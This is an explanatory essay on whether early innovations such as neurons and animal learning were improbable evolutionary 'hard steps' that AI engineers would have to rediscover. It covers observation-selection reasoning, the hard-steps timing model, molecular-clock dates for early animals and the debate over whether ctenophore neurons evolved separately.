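# Were early neural and learning innovations hard steps that AI engineers must rediscover?

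## What would it mean for engineers to have to rediscover an evolutionary innovation?

Nervous systems, brains and most of the ways animals learn are evolutionary innovations that earlier life lacked and some animal lineages acquired more than half a billion years ago. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to get machines to do what these innovations let animals do. People have long looked to evolution for a clue to how hard this is, because human intelligence shows that ordinary matter can think. This clue is good only if evolution did not need an extremely unlikely accident. A hard step is an evolutionary change that intelligent life needed and whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If the first neurons (the signalling cells of nervous systems) or some early way of learning were a hard step, engineers might be looking for something that natural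 selection would almost never produce.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

Evolution has been used as a reason for optimism about AI since at least the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written when human-level performance still seemed far off, Moravec (1976) argued that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. One of his examples was the octopus, whose large brain and image-forming eyes evolved separately from ours. In a Cousteau film that he cited, an octopus works out that it must pull the cork from a sunken fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. Moravec compared the situation to flight, because birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly long before anyone built an aircraft.

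In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did it, people can probably do it too before long, meaning within centuries. Evolution has no foresight, so creatures with foresight ought to be faster. Among the objections Chalmers listed was that evolution "needed an enormous amount of luck". He replied by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny the first premise, which he judged plausible. Rewording the premises gives no evidence about how much luck evolution needed.

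Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, went after that gap. They spelled the argument out roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.

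"Non-hard" means, roughly, that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. A variant replaces steps 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution in a program that varies and selects artificial creatures. Both versions depend on step 2. If intelligence was a fluke, simulating one Earth would almost certainly not produce it, and the programmers would have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

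The problem is in step 2. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces one. The inhabitants of that planet would see an unbroken run of successes in their past, exactly as they would if intelligence were easy to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where every step needed to produce them has already happened. The octopus is less affected by this bias as evidence, since observers need not share their planet with a second intelligent lineage. The existence of humans is much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and on some accounts of how to reason about such cases it is no evidence at all.

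### The worry about early neurons

In convergent evolution, the same kind of trait appears independently in separate lineages. Such a trait cannot have needed a once-in-a-universe accident, at least given what those lineages already had. Shulman and Bostrom apply this argument to octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex learning, memory and tool use developed from that start more than once. So the evolution from worm to crow probably required no such accident, unless the cleverness of crows and octopuses rests on designs that could never scale up to human intelligence.

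But these clever animals all descend from the worm, which already had neurons, so we can't learn how hard it was to get a nervous system in the first place by counting them. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that luck with geology or meteor impacts would correspond to any problem for AI designers. They find it "somewhat less implausible" that early neurons "conceal extraordinary design difficulty", since even computer models that predict the behavior of single neurons well might have small flaws that matter.

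They raise a subtler possibility, that some obscure mechanism in the worm made all later brains possible and was itself a fluke. Eyes offer a parallel. Eyes appear to have evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share some control genes, which their common ancestor already had. In slides on the same theme, Shulman described three possibilities that are consistent with the cleverness of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm, the last stretch from crow to human may be a hard step, or the worm's brain design may itself have been a lucky find that happened to be easy to extend.

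The worry is modest, because Shulman and Bostrom had no evidence that neurons were improbable and argued only that the usual evidence cannot rule this out. They also assumed that nervous systems evolved once, which biologists now dispute. And the neuron may have been a smaller step than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that cells could respond electrically and secrete chemical signals before there were nervous systems, and that the voltage-sensitive channels neurons rely on are older than animals. Combining these parts may still have been unlikely.

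### When an improbable innovation is bad news

Suppose the worry is right and the first neurons were a hard step. Step 2 of the argument then fails, and the mere fact that evolution produced intelligence no longer gives any assurance that engineers can. Losing a reason for confidence is different from gaining a reason to expect failure, however. An innovation is bad news for AI only if all of the following hold:

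- **Improbability:** evolution was very unlikely to produce it.
- **Algorithm:** it supplies a learning algorithm and not only a substrate.
- **No easier route:** engineers cannot get the same function by simpler means.

A learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes a system's later behavior. The substrate is the material that carries out the rule, such as cells and molecules in an animal or transistors in a computer. "Strengthen the link between two units that are active at the same time" is the same learning algorithm whether the link is a junction between two cells or a number in a memory chip. Engineers who already have a working substrate may have nothing to learn from another one, however remarkable its chemistry. In practice the algorithm and the substrate can be hard to separate, because a rule that runs efficiently in cells may be far too slow on a chip.

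AI researchers were arguing over this distinction half a century ago. Moravec blamed the substrate, because he thought the machines of 1976 were up to a million times too slow to match human vision and hearing. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, suggests instead that the ideas of the day might be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power. On that view, AI lacked an algorithm that faster chips would not supply.

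An evolutionary innovation could be extremely improbable without being an obstacle to engineers. Suppose that almost no living planet would ever produce feathers. Birds need them to fly, but engineers could build aircraft without reinventing them, because feathers are only one material for making a surface that generates lift. Bats and insects get their lift from membranes, and aircraft get it from metal wings. As Moravec noted, the obstacle for early aviators was getting enough engine power for the weight.

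AI engineers can skip some evolutionary innovations, just as aircraft engineers could skip feathers. Every animal needs the molecules that supply its cells with energy, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that refining such molecules may have used up a large share of all the selection that has occurred on Earth. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to repeat that work. Similarly, if the improbable step in evolving neurons was getting a living cell to carry fast signals without dying, it has no bearing on how hard AI is to build.

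A learning algorithm that was nearly out of reach for evolution need not be out of reach for a designer, who may have an easier route to it. Natural selection can get stuck with a design when every small change makes it worse, whereas an engineer can throw the design away. Engineers might derive the algorithm from mathematics or find a different one that does the same job. They can also copy the brain. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so a close enough simulation would behave intelligently, and nobody would have to repeat the search that produced the brain. But somebody would have to know which features of a real neuron the simulation must include.

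### Neurons, learning and their artificial counterparts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and sends electrical and chemical signals to other cells. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and changing the strength of synapses is one of the main ways nervous systems store what they learn. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, neurons give an animal fast and efficient coordination across the whole body, but they require considerable energy and developmental resources. Sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat animals of the sea floor) have no neurons. The neurons of cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, from worms to people) almost certainly share one origin. Comb jellies also have neurons, but it is unclear whether theirs share that origin.

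A nerve net is a nervous system spread through the body with no central concentration of neurons. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* has one. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* notes that biologists consider nerve nets the oldest type of nervous system. A brain is a concentration of neurons that gathers signals from many senses and controls the whole body.

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, a lasting drop in response, not due merely to fatigue, when a harmless stimulus is repeated, as when a snail stops flinching at a tap. Associative learning is learning that one event predicts another, or that an action leads to an outcome, as when a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. Reinforcement learning is using reward and punishment to learn which actions to take. Engineers use the same term for a family of programs that adjust their behavior to collect more reward.

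An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by connection strengths $w_i$, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$, so its output is $f(\sum_i w_i x_i)$. Training changes only the strengths. Backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, works backwards from the error $E$ at the output to compute how much each connection contributed to it. The training program then changes each strength by a small step, $-\eta\,\partial E/\partial w_i$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats the process over many examples.

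### From the first animals to the Cambrian

Moravec's 1976 chart dated the neuron to a billion years ago. Recent estimates are younger, but they differ by more than 100 million years because of the method used to make them. Biologists date ancient branchings with a molecular clock. They compare the genes of living groups and use fossils to convert the differences into years. An undoubted fossil sets the latest possible date for each branching, but the earliest possible date has to be inferred from rocks that should contain the animals and don't.

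Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, base their age limit for the first animals on the Lantian fossil beds in China, which are about 602 million years old and contain many well-preserved algae but no convincing animals. One of their main analyses dates the last common ancestor of living animals to between 599 and 590 million years ago. Averaged over all their analyses, the range is 613 to 593 million years ago, according to *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans*.

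Rocks can lack animal fossils even if animals existed when they formed. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, found an example in Mongolia's Kheseen beds, which formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The beds contain many of the same microfossils as the Weng'an beds in China, which Carlisle and colleagues had used to set the maximum age of bilaterians. The fossils are just as finely preserved at Kheseen, but there are no recognizable animals there either. Using older rocks to set the maximum age, Lole Durbin and colleagues place the first animals at roughly 800 to 700 million years ago.

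| Last common ancestor of | Lole Durbin and colleagues | Carlisle and colleagues | Earliest fossil evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living animals | 791–746 | 599–590 | About 574 (bodies); about 650 (chemical traces of sponges) |
| Eumetazoans, including cnidarians and bilaterians | 745–709 | 587–580 | About 561 (a cnidarian) |
| Bilaterians | 692–667 | 578–568 | About 560–555 (trails and a disputed body fossil) |

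*Millions of years ago. The figures for Lole Durbin and colleagues are central estimates under three choices of limiting rock, with margins of 26 to 54 million years either way.*

The older dates seem more likely to be right. Kheseen supports them, and so do the chemical traces of sponges, which do not fit the younger timescale, though Carlisle and colleagues regard those traces as questionable. But the older dates are still uncertain. Lole Durbin and colleagues found that moving the limit by 240 million years moved the estimated origin of animals by 200 million, and they concede that the rocks they used to set their own limit fall short of the standard they would like.

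There is no fossil of the first neuron. If cnidarians and bilaterians inherited neurons from a common ancestor, neurons are at least as old as that ancestor, so their minimum age depends on the date assigned to it. Published dates differ. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* puts the split between the two groups more than 650 million years ago, with neurons already present, while *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* says the earliest neural systems probably arose in the late Ediacaran, just before the Cambrian period.

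The Cambrian is firmly dated. The International Commission on Stratigraphy, or ICS (2026), which keeps the official geological timescale, places it between 538.8 ± 0.6 and 486.85 ± 1.5 million years ago. Animals with elaborate brains lived in its early part. Strausfeld, Andrew and colleagues (2025), in *Brain anatomy of the Cambrian fossil Jianfengia multisegmentalis informs euarthropod phylogeny*, studied six specimens of a small arthropod from Chinese rocks more than 514 million years old. They interpreted the dark residues in its head as nerve tissue, with three nested visual centers behind each compound eye, as in living crustaceans. Because hand tracing can be biased by what the tracer hopes to see, they also had software pick out the darkest marks in two specimens, and the result closely matched their tracings. On the younger timescale, at most about 70 million years separate the common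 ancestor of jellyfish and arthropods from a brain with a recognizably modern layout. On the older timescale, the gap is around 200 million years.

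## How can we tell whether a past innovation was improbable?

Observers who need neurons will always find neurons in their own past, so the presence of neurons on Earth is a poor guide to how easily they evolve. Echolocation in bats is more informative because human existence doesn't depend on it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who initially thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets that have observers like us. After finding it on Earth, that person should consider the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. When observers do need an innovation, the evidence has to come from facts that their existence doesn't guarantee, such as how many times the innovation arose and when.

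### Counting independent origins

Suppose that independent origins of some indispensable innovation occur at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per habitable planet. The number of origins on a planet then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events, and the probability of exactly $k$ origins is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. Observers only ever live on planets with at least one, so we divide each probability by $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Here is how an easy innovation, with an average of two origins per planet, compares with a hard one that averages one in a million:

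| Origins on a planet with observers | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | What the outcome favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0.31 | Almost 1 | "Hard," by about 3 to 1 |
| Two or more | 0.69 | 0.0000005 | "Easy," by over a million to 1 |

A single origin is weak evidence that an innovation was hard. It would raise someone's confidence from 50% to only 76%, because easy innovations also arise just once on almost a third of the planets that have them. A second origin would be nearly conclusive evidence that the innovation was easy.

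A second independent origin would be decisive only against the hypothesis that the innovation was extremely hard. An innovation that averages 0.1 origins per planet is still a hard step, because its expected waiting time is ten times the habitable period. Yet it arises more than once on about 5% of the planets where it arises at all. A second origin therefore favors "easy" over this level of difficulty by only 14 to 1.

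The million-to-one ratio also assumes that the second origin certainly happened. Suppose instead that the biological evidence for it is nine times as likely if there were two origins as if there was one. That evidence then favors "easy" over "hard" by only about 6.5 to 1, because if the innovation was hard, a mistake by biologists is far more likely than a second origin, which would be a one-in-two-million coincidence.

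Even if an innovation evolved more than once, each origin may have depended on the same improbable earlier step. The many kinds of eye, for example, share their light-sensitive proteins. If two lineages separately evolved neurons using genes they had both inherited, we would learn that neurons evolve easily once an animal has those genes, but not how hard it was for the genes themselves to evolve.

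A single origin can also mislead, because the first lineage to acquire an innovation may occupy the niche so thoroughly that no other lineage gets a chance to evolve it. If that always happens, easy and hard innovations both appear exactly once, and the 3 to 1 odds in favor of "hard" fall to even.

Shulman and Bostrom's examples of traits that evolved more than once all arose after neurons did. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do. A crow, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and recognize themselves in mirrors. Humans last shared an ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago and with elephants about 100 million years ago, so these abilities evolved separately in several lineages and are unlikely to have required extreme luck.

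We can be less certain about the rest of the path to human intelligence, partly because these brains might not scale up. Chess programs, similarly, beat people at chess with methods that do not extend to much else. Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once on Earth. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach it may prevent a second from doing so, and they attribute the extinction of all other hominids to humans.

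### Self-sampling and self-indication

Dividing by the chance of at least one origin commits us to one side of an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also take their own existence as a reason to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist.

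Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up and see that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you should be 100/101 confident of heads, because everyone would be in one of those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. With self-indication, you should have considered tails 100 times as likely before you saw your room number, and seeing it brings you back to even odds.

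Under self-sampling, if the reference class is the members of civilizations, the successes in their own past are no evidence either way, and the table above applies. Self-indication instead weights each hypothesis by the number of planets that would have observers like us. Exactly one origin occurs on 27% of habitable planets if the innovation is easy and on one in a million if it is hard. If the later steps are equally likely in both cases, a single origin favors "easy" by about 270,000 to 1 under self-indication, whereas it favors "hard" by 3 to 1 under self-sampling.

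Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption hardly needs fossils to judge how hard intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that such a person should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was not extremely hard, even if all the other evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. They add that the assumption does not favor intelligence being as easy as possible to evolve, because humans arrived late in Earth's history and see no aliens.

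Self-indication has other strange consequences, however. Anyone who accepts it and gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It also seems suspicious to learn so much about biology from the fact that we exist. People who share that suspicion are left with self-sampling, under which the details of Earth's history matter much more. Under either assumption, a confirmed second origin of an innovation is evidence that the innovation was easy to evolve.

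### Timing and the hard-steps model

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) updates a model that Carter, a physicist, first proposed in 1983. He had noticed a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet has a similar order of time left before the aging Sun makes it uninhabitable. Nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, observers should mostly find themselves on young planets. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a fluke. If it usually takes far longer, it never evolves on most planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to evolve late. Carter chose the last explanation, along with the idea that a few of the steps were hard.

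We can't tell how improbable a hard step was from how long it took if we see only the successes. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour in total to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the times, sorted by length, are 18 seconds and about 5, 15, 17 and 19 minutes. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks, but you can't tell which of the others belongs to the 100-hour lock. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would look much the same, because anyone who succeeded must have opened it within the hour.

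The mathematics is simple if each hard step can happen only after the one before it and has a constant, tiny chance per year. Given that all $n$ steps happened within a window of length $T$, their dates are distributed like $n$ darts thrown at random at a line of that length. The darts cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, including the one left over at the end, and each piece has an average length of $T/(n+1)$. The first piece is longer than $x$ only if every dart misses the first stretch of length $x$, and all the pieces follow the same distribution, so for any given piece

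$$P(\text{gap} > x) = \left(1 - \frac{x}{T}\right)^n.$$

The result no longer depends on how difficult the steps are. The same model is also used outside astronomy. According to Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, cancer researchers have applied it since the 1950s to cells that need several rare mutations to become cancerous, and it fits the timing of cancers.

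The habitable time remaining after we evolved gives a rough estimate of $n$, the number of hard steps. Carter at first thought the Earth had about five billion habitable years left, which suggested one or two hard steps. When later climate models cut that to about one billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. With 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5, a planet with seven hard steps would have a 21% chance of finishing as early as ours did, and a planet with twenty would have about a 1% chance. So there may have been a handful of hard steps, but probably not dozens.

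If neurons and brains were two successive hard steps out of five in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that they would be less than 100 million years apart is $1-(1-0.1/5.5)^5$, or about 9%. The gap between the common ancestor of jellyfish and arthropods and the brain of *Jianfengia* is 70 million years on the younger timescale and 200 million on the older one. The chance of a gap that short is 6% on the younger timescale and 17% on the older one. Neurons may be older than that ancestor and brains are probably older than that fossil, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

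This is weak evidence against treating neurons and brains as two separate hard steps. Five hard steps have four gaps between them, and the chance that at least one gap is under 100 million years is 31%. That figure applies if we picked out neurons and brains because they are close together. The evidence is much stronger if the origin of animals was also a hard step. Three successive hard steps would fall within 100 million years only 0.3% of the time, and within 250 million years, roughly the span on the older timescale, about 2% of the time.

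It is therefore reasonable to allow one hard step between the first animals and the first brains, but to be reluctant to allow three. We can't tell from the dates which innovation that step would be. Someone who lists "animals" as a hard step may have the right period but the wrong innovation, because multicellular bodies could have been easy to evolve and neurons hard.

The model can also miss improbable steps. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend it to include catastrophes that undo a step. If early animals with neurons were always in danger of dying out, brains would evolve mostly on planets where they followed neurons quickly, so two hard steps could occur close together after all. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar objection and think that plausible rates of catastrophe would not change the conclusions very much.

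Improbability is harder to detect in what Hanson and colleagues call a "try-once" step, which succeeds or fails immediately and allows no second attempt. Shulman and Bostrom give an example. Perhaps some nervous system evolves quickly on almost every planet with animals, but nearly all of them are of a kind that can never evolve into a human brain, and whichever comes first takes over the niche. Almost every planet would then be stuck, and the few lucky ones would show no unusual delay. Timing therefore can't rule out the possibility that the wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses had an unusually good design.

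### What the published lists contain

Researchers who propose hard steps usually look for changes that were necessary for humans to evolve and that happened only once. Several also require the steps to be well spaced in time. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compiles eight lists of proposed hard steps from 1983 to 2021, merging entries that overlap.

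| Candidate | Lists that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 |
| *Homo sapiens*, human intelligence or civilization | 8 |
| Eukaryotic cells (complex cells with a nucleus) | 6 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 |
| Complex or animal multicellularity | 4 |
| Rise of oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 |
| Fermentation of glucose; aerobic respiration; eye precursor; chordates; internal skeleton; land ecosystems; animal intelligence | 1 each |

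None of the lists includes neurons or the first brain. The nearest entries are "animal intelligence," chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) and the eye precursor. Carter's 1983 list included a "final breakthrough in cerebral development," but Mills and colleagues take that to mean something in the human line after it split from chimpanzees. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman mentions brains as an example of a step that someone might be confident was hard, without arguing that it was.

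A newer proposal also leaves out neurons. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that in both cases a code had to arise together with the machinery that reads it, and had to help specify or maintain that machinery. They cite a longer list of biological codes that includes neural ones, but single out only the genetic code and symbolic language.

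The absence of neurons from the lists is weak evidence that they were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues complain that astrophysicists, economists and futurists have done most of the work on the hard-steps model, with few evolutionary biologists taking part. The steps are also supposed to be well spaced in time, so an author who has already listed animals has no room for neurons, which evolved soon afterwards.

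### Hard steps or late openings?

Mills and colleagues, who are earth scientists and astronomers, doubt that there were any hard steps. They offer two explanations besides improbability for an innovation that seems to have happened only once. The first organisms to have it may have kept others from evolving it later, by outcompeting them or changing the environment. Or it may have evolved more than once, but the other lineages died out and left no trace we can recognize.

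Mills and colleagues' best example of an independent origin that could easily have gone unnoticed is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned captured bacteria directly into permanent photosynthetic organs only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of algae and land plants. *Paulinella* did something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, they argue, paleontologists would almost certainly not recognize its fossils as a second case.

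Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because Earth became habitable for them late. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. This would explain Carter's coincidence without improbable steps, though Mills and colleagues describe their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. The case is less clear for animals, because researchers disagree about whether oxygen was still too low for them shortly before they appeared.

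Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps against this kind of explanation. He agrees that the environment caused long delays but traces them to biology. Oxygen built up because cyanobacteria had evolved a way to split water, an ability that evolved only once. With such delays included, the model allows only two or three hard steps before humans. Watson also argues that hard steps explain why we see no aliens and why the most difficult transitions are spread so evenly through Earth's history. The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because he rejects candidates that are bunched together.

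Carter answered the oxygen argument differently. Even if intelligent life became possible only when oxygen rose, about a billion years ago, only about another billion years remain, so humans still arrived late enough to suggest one or two hard steps. Using this two-billion-year window barely changes the conclusion about neurons and brains. With two hard steps, the chance of a gap under 100 million years is about 10%, compared with 9% before.

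The argument of Mills and colleagues does more to weaken the inference from a single origin. A single origin favored the view that a step was hard by only 3 to 1, and it may not favor that view at all if early animals competed with rivals that later went extinct. A second kind of nervous system could have evolved before the Cambrian and died out without leaving a recognizable fossil. Comb jellies may have a second kind that survived.

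## Did neurons evolve once or twice?

Ctenophores, or comb jellies, are marine animals whose neurons differ so much from those of other animals that some biologists think the two kinds evolved separately. Whether they are right depends partly on where ctenophores belong in the animal family tree.

### How the family tree bears on neurons

Living animals fall into five groups: sponges, ctenophores, placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians. Genetic comparisons consistently place the last three on one branch. Biologists disagree about whether sponges or ctenophores split off first. Ctenophores, cnidarians and bilaterians have neurons, but sponges and placozoans do not.

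If sponges split from the other animals first, a single origin is easy to accept, because neurons could have evolved once in the ancestor of all the rest. If ctenophores split first, either the ancestor of all animals had neurons, which sponges and placozoans later lost, or it had none and ctenophores evolved their own.

The table gives the fewest gains and losses of neurons that each history requires. These numbers also depend on where placozoans sit in the evolutionary tree. They may be the closest relatives of cnidarians, or they may have branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated.

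| Shape of the tree | If neurons evolved once | If neurons evolved twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ctenophores first, placozoans closest to cnidarians | 1 gain, 2 losses | 2 gains, 1 loss |
| Ctenophores first, placozoans branch off earlier | 1 gain, 2 losses | 2 gains |
| Sponges first, placozoans closest to cnidarians | 1 gain, 1 loss | 2 gains, 1 loss |
| Sponges first, placozoans branch off earlier | 1 gain, 1 loss | 2 gains |

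A single origin of neurons is clearly the simpler explanation only if sponges split off first and placozoans are the closest relatives of cnidarians. The other possible evolutionary trees require one or two fewer losses of neurons if neurons evolved twice, so the choice depends on how much easier it is to lose neurons than to evolve them. Knowing the correct tree would change how likely each answer is, but it would not establish how many times neurons evolved.

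### Which branch split first?

Throughout the twentieth century, zoologists assumed that sponges were the first group to split from all other animals. In 2008, Casey Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes from 77 species, and their analysis placed the ctenophore split first instead. Moroz and Kohn point out in *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* (2016) that these species included only two ctenophores, two sponges and no placozoans. Dunn and colleagues called the result provisional.

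Later studies have disagreed. Reviewing the dispute in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, Spang and Pisani (2026) write that every new data set could support either tree, depending on which species the researchers included and how they modeled genetic change. The results conflict because the genetic signal is so faint. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026), less than five million years may have passed between the first split and the second. Few mutations could accumulate in that time, and some 600 million years of further change have since obscured them.

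Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, compared which genes sit together on the same chromosome, a signal that fades more slowly. If two chromosomes fuse and later rearrangements mix their genes, evolution is very unlikely to sort those genes back into the two original sets. Animals that share such a mixture therefore probably inherited it from a common ancestor.

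Schultz and colleagues compared animals with their single-celled relatives to find out which gene arrangements came first. They found seven chromosome fusions that sponges share with cnidarians and bilaterians. The same genes are still on separate chromosomes in ctenophores and in one or more of the single-celled relatives. In four of the seven fusions, the genes have also mixed in sponges, which makes those fusions very hard to reverse. No fusion supported sponges as the first animal branch.

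Few genes are still linked after so long, which is the weak point of this evidence. The sets that Schultz and colleagues traced back to the first animals contain only 5 to 29 genes each, so some could be coincidences. To check, they randomly shuffled the genes of all the species ten million times by computer, and sets of eight or more genes never arose.

*Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (Copley 2025) showed that this test exaggerates the evidence. Sponges and cnidarians have similar chromosomes because they are related, but shuffling every species separately treats them as if they were independent. To demonstrate the problem, Copley compared a sponge with a sea anemone, then added a fake third species that was an exact copy of the anemone. The copy added no information, yet shuffling all three made the shared sets look much more significant.

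Copley then used a test that avoids this mistake, and only three of the seven fusions passed. In two of those three, the genes have barely mixed in sponges, so the fusion could have later reversed. In the third, the two sets of genes also share a chromosome in one of the single-celled relatives. Schultz and colleagues had explained this as a separate, coincidental fusion.

Schultz, Blümel and colleagues compared 5,821 genomes in *Topological mixing and irreversibility in animal chromosome evolution* and found that each of the 406 possible pairings of 29 ancestral chromosome groups has fused somewhere among animals. One shared fusion could therefore be a coincidence, though several would be harder to explain that way. Copley's reanalysis weakens the case for ctenophores but gives no positive support to sponges.

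In November 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published the most prominent recent case for sponges, an analysis in *Science* that put them first. Dunn and colleagues found errors in it, Steenwyk and King asked for a retraction, and the journal retracted the paper on February 5, 2026. In the retraction notice, the editor-in-chief, Thorp (2026), named two errors. The data set had unequal numbers of sponges and ctenophores, which biased one of the scoring measures. Part of the analysis also collapsed branching points inside the trees, which the software did not handle properly. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support ctenophores.

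Spang and Pisani, writing the same month, were certain only that the discussion is "far from closed." *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland* (McIlroy, 2026) describes a more recent fossil find, a soft-bodied animal about 551 million years old, as a likely early relative of ctenophores. Sponges and ctenophores had separated long before then, so the fossil cannot show which of them split first from other animals.

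Ctenophores are somewhat more likely than sponges to have been the first branch of the animal tree, since the surviving chromosome evidence favors them and the latest analysis in favor of sponges has failed. But the difference is small, and most of the argument about whether neurons evolved once or twice has to rest on evidence from neurons themselves.

### The case for two origins

Neurons in humans and many other animals signal to one another with a shared set of chemicals called transmitters. Moroz and Kohn report that ctenophores lack most of them. Ctenophore genomes have no genes for the enzymes that make acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine or histamine, and very sensitive chemical tests did not detect these substances. Ctenophores do make GABA, a common transmitter in other animals, but it has been found in their muscles and not their neurons. Glutamate, which makes their muscles contract,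 is the best candidate for a transmitter they share with us.

The genes differ too. Moroz and Kohn examined more than 100 genes associated with neurons or synapses in bilaterians, and found none that marks neurons in every animal that has them. Ctenophores turn on many of these genes before they develop any neurons. Many of the genes also occur in sponges, which have no neurons.

Ctenophore synapses also look unusual under an electron microscope. A single row of vesicles, the small packets that hold transmitter, lines the membrane on the sending side. A flattened sac sits behind the vesicles, followed by one or more mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Biologists call this arrangement a presynaptic triad. The dense patch that marks the receiving side of many other animals' synapses is less prominent in ctenophores.

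Moroz and Kohn conclude that the ancestor of all animals had no neurons. They view "neuron" as a functional term, like "eye," that can apply to cells with separate evolutionary histories.

These differences are weaker evidence for two origins than they seem, because ctenophores have been evolving separately for about 600 million years or more and could have replaced many features of their neurons in that time. The missing transmitters are especially weak evidence. Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, concludes that acetylcholine and the monoamines, such as serotonin and dopamine, first became transmitters in bilaterians. If so, jellyfish neurons also lack them, even though they almost certainly share an origin with ours.

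### The case for one origin

The best evidence for a single origin comes from neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals. In *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* (2022), Hayakawa, Guzman and colleagues searched for one common type of neuropeptide in a ctenophore, a sea anemone and a freshwater sponge. They identified peptides from 13 precursor proteins in the ctenophore and 15 in the anemone, but none in the sponge. Antibody staining showed that some of the ctenophore peptides are in neurons. Ctenophore larvae opened their mouths when the researchers added a synthetic copy of one peptide to the water, but a peptide with the same sequence in reverse had no such effect.

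Ctenophores, cnidarians and bilaterians use related enzymes to cut peptides out of longer proteins, modify them chemically and break them down after use. The ctenophore peptides themselves do not resemble those of other animals. The cells that make the peptides also share many of the genes for releasing vesicles and several families of genes that direct the development of neurons. Hayakawa and colleagues infer from these similarities that peptide-based nervous systems have a common origin.

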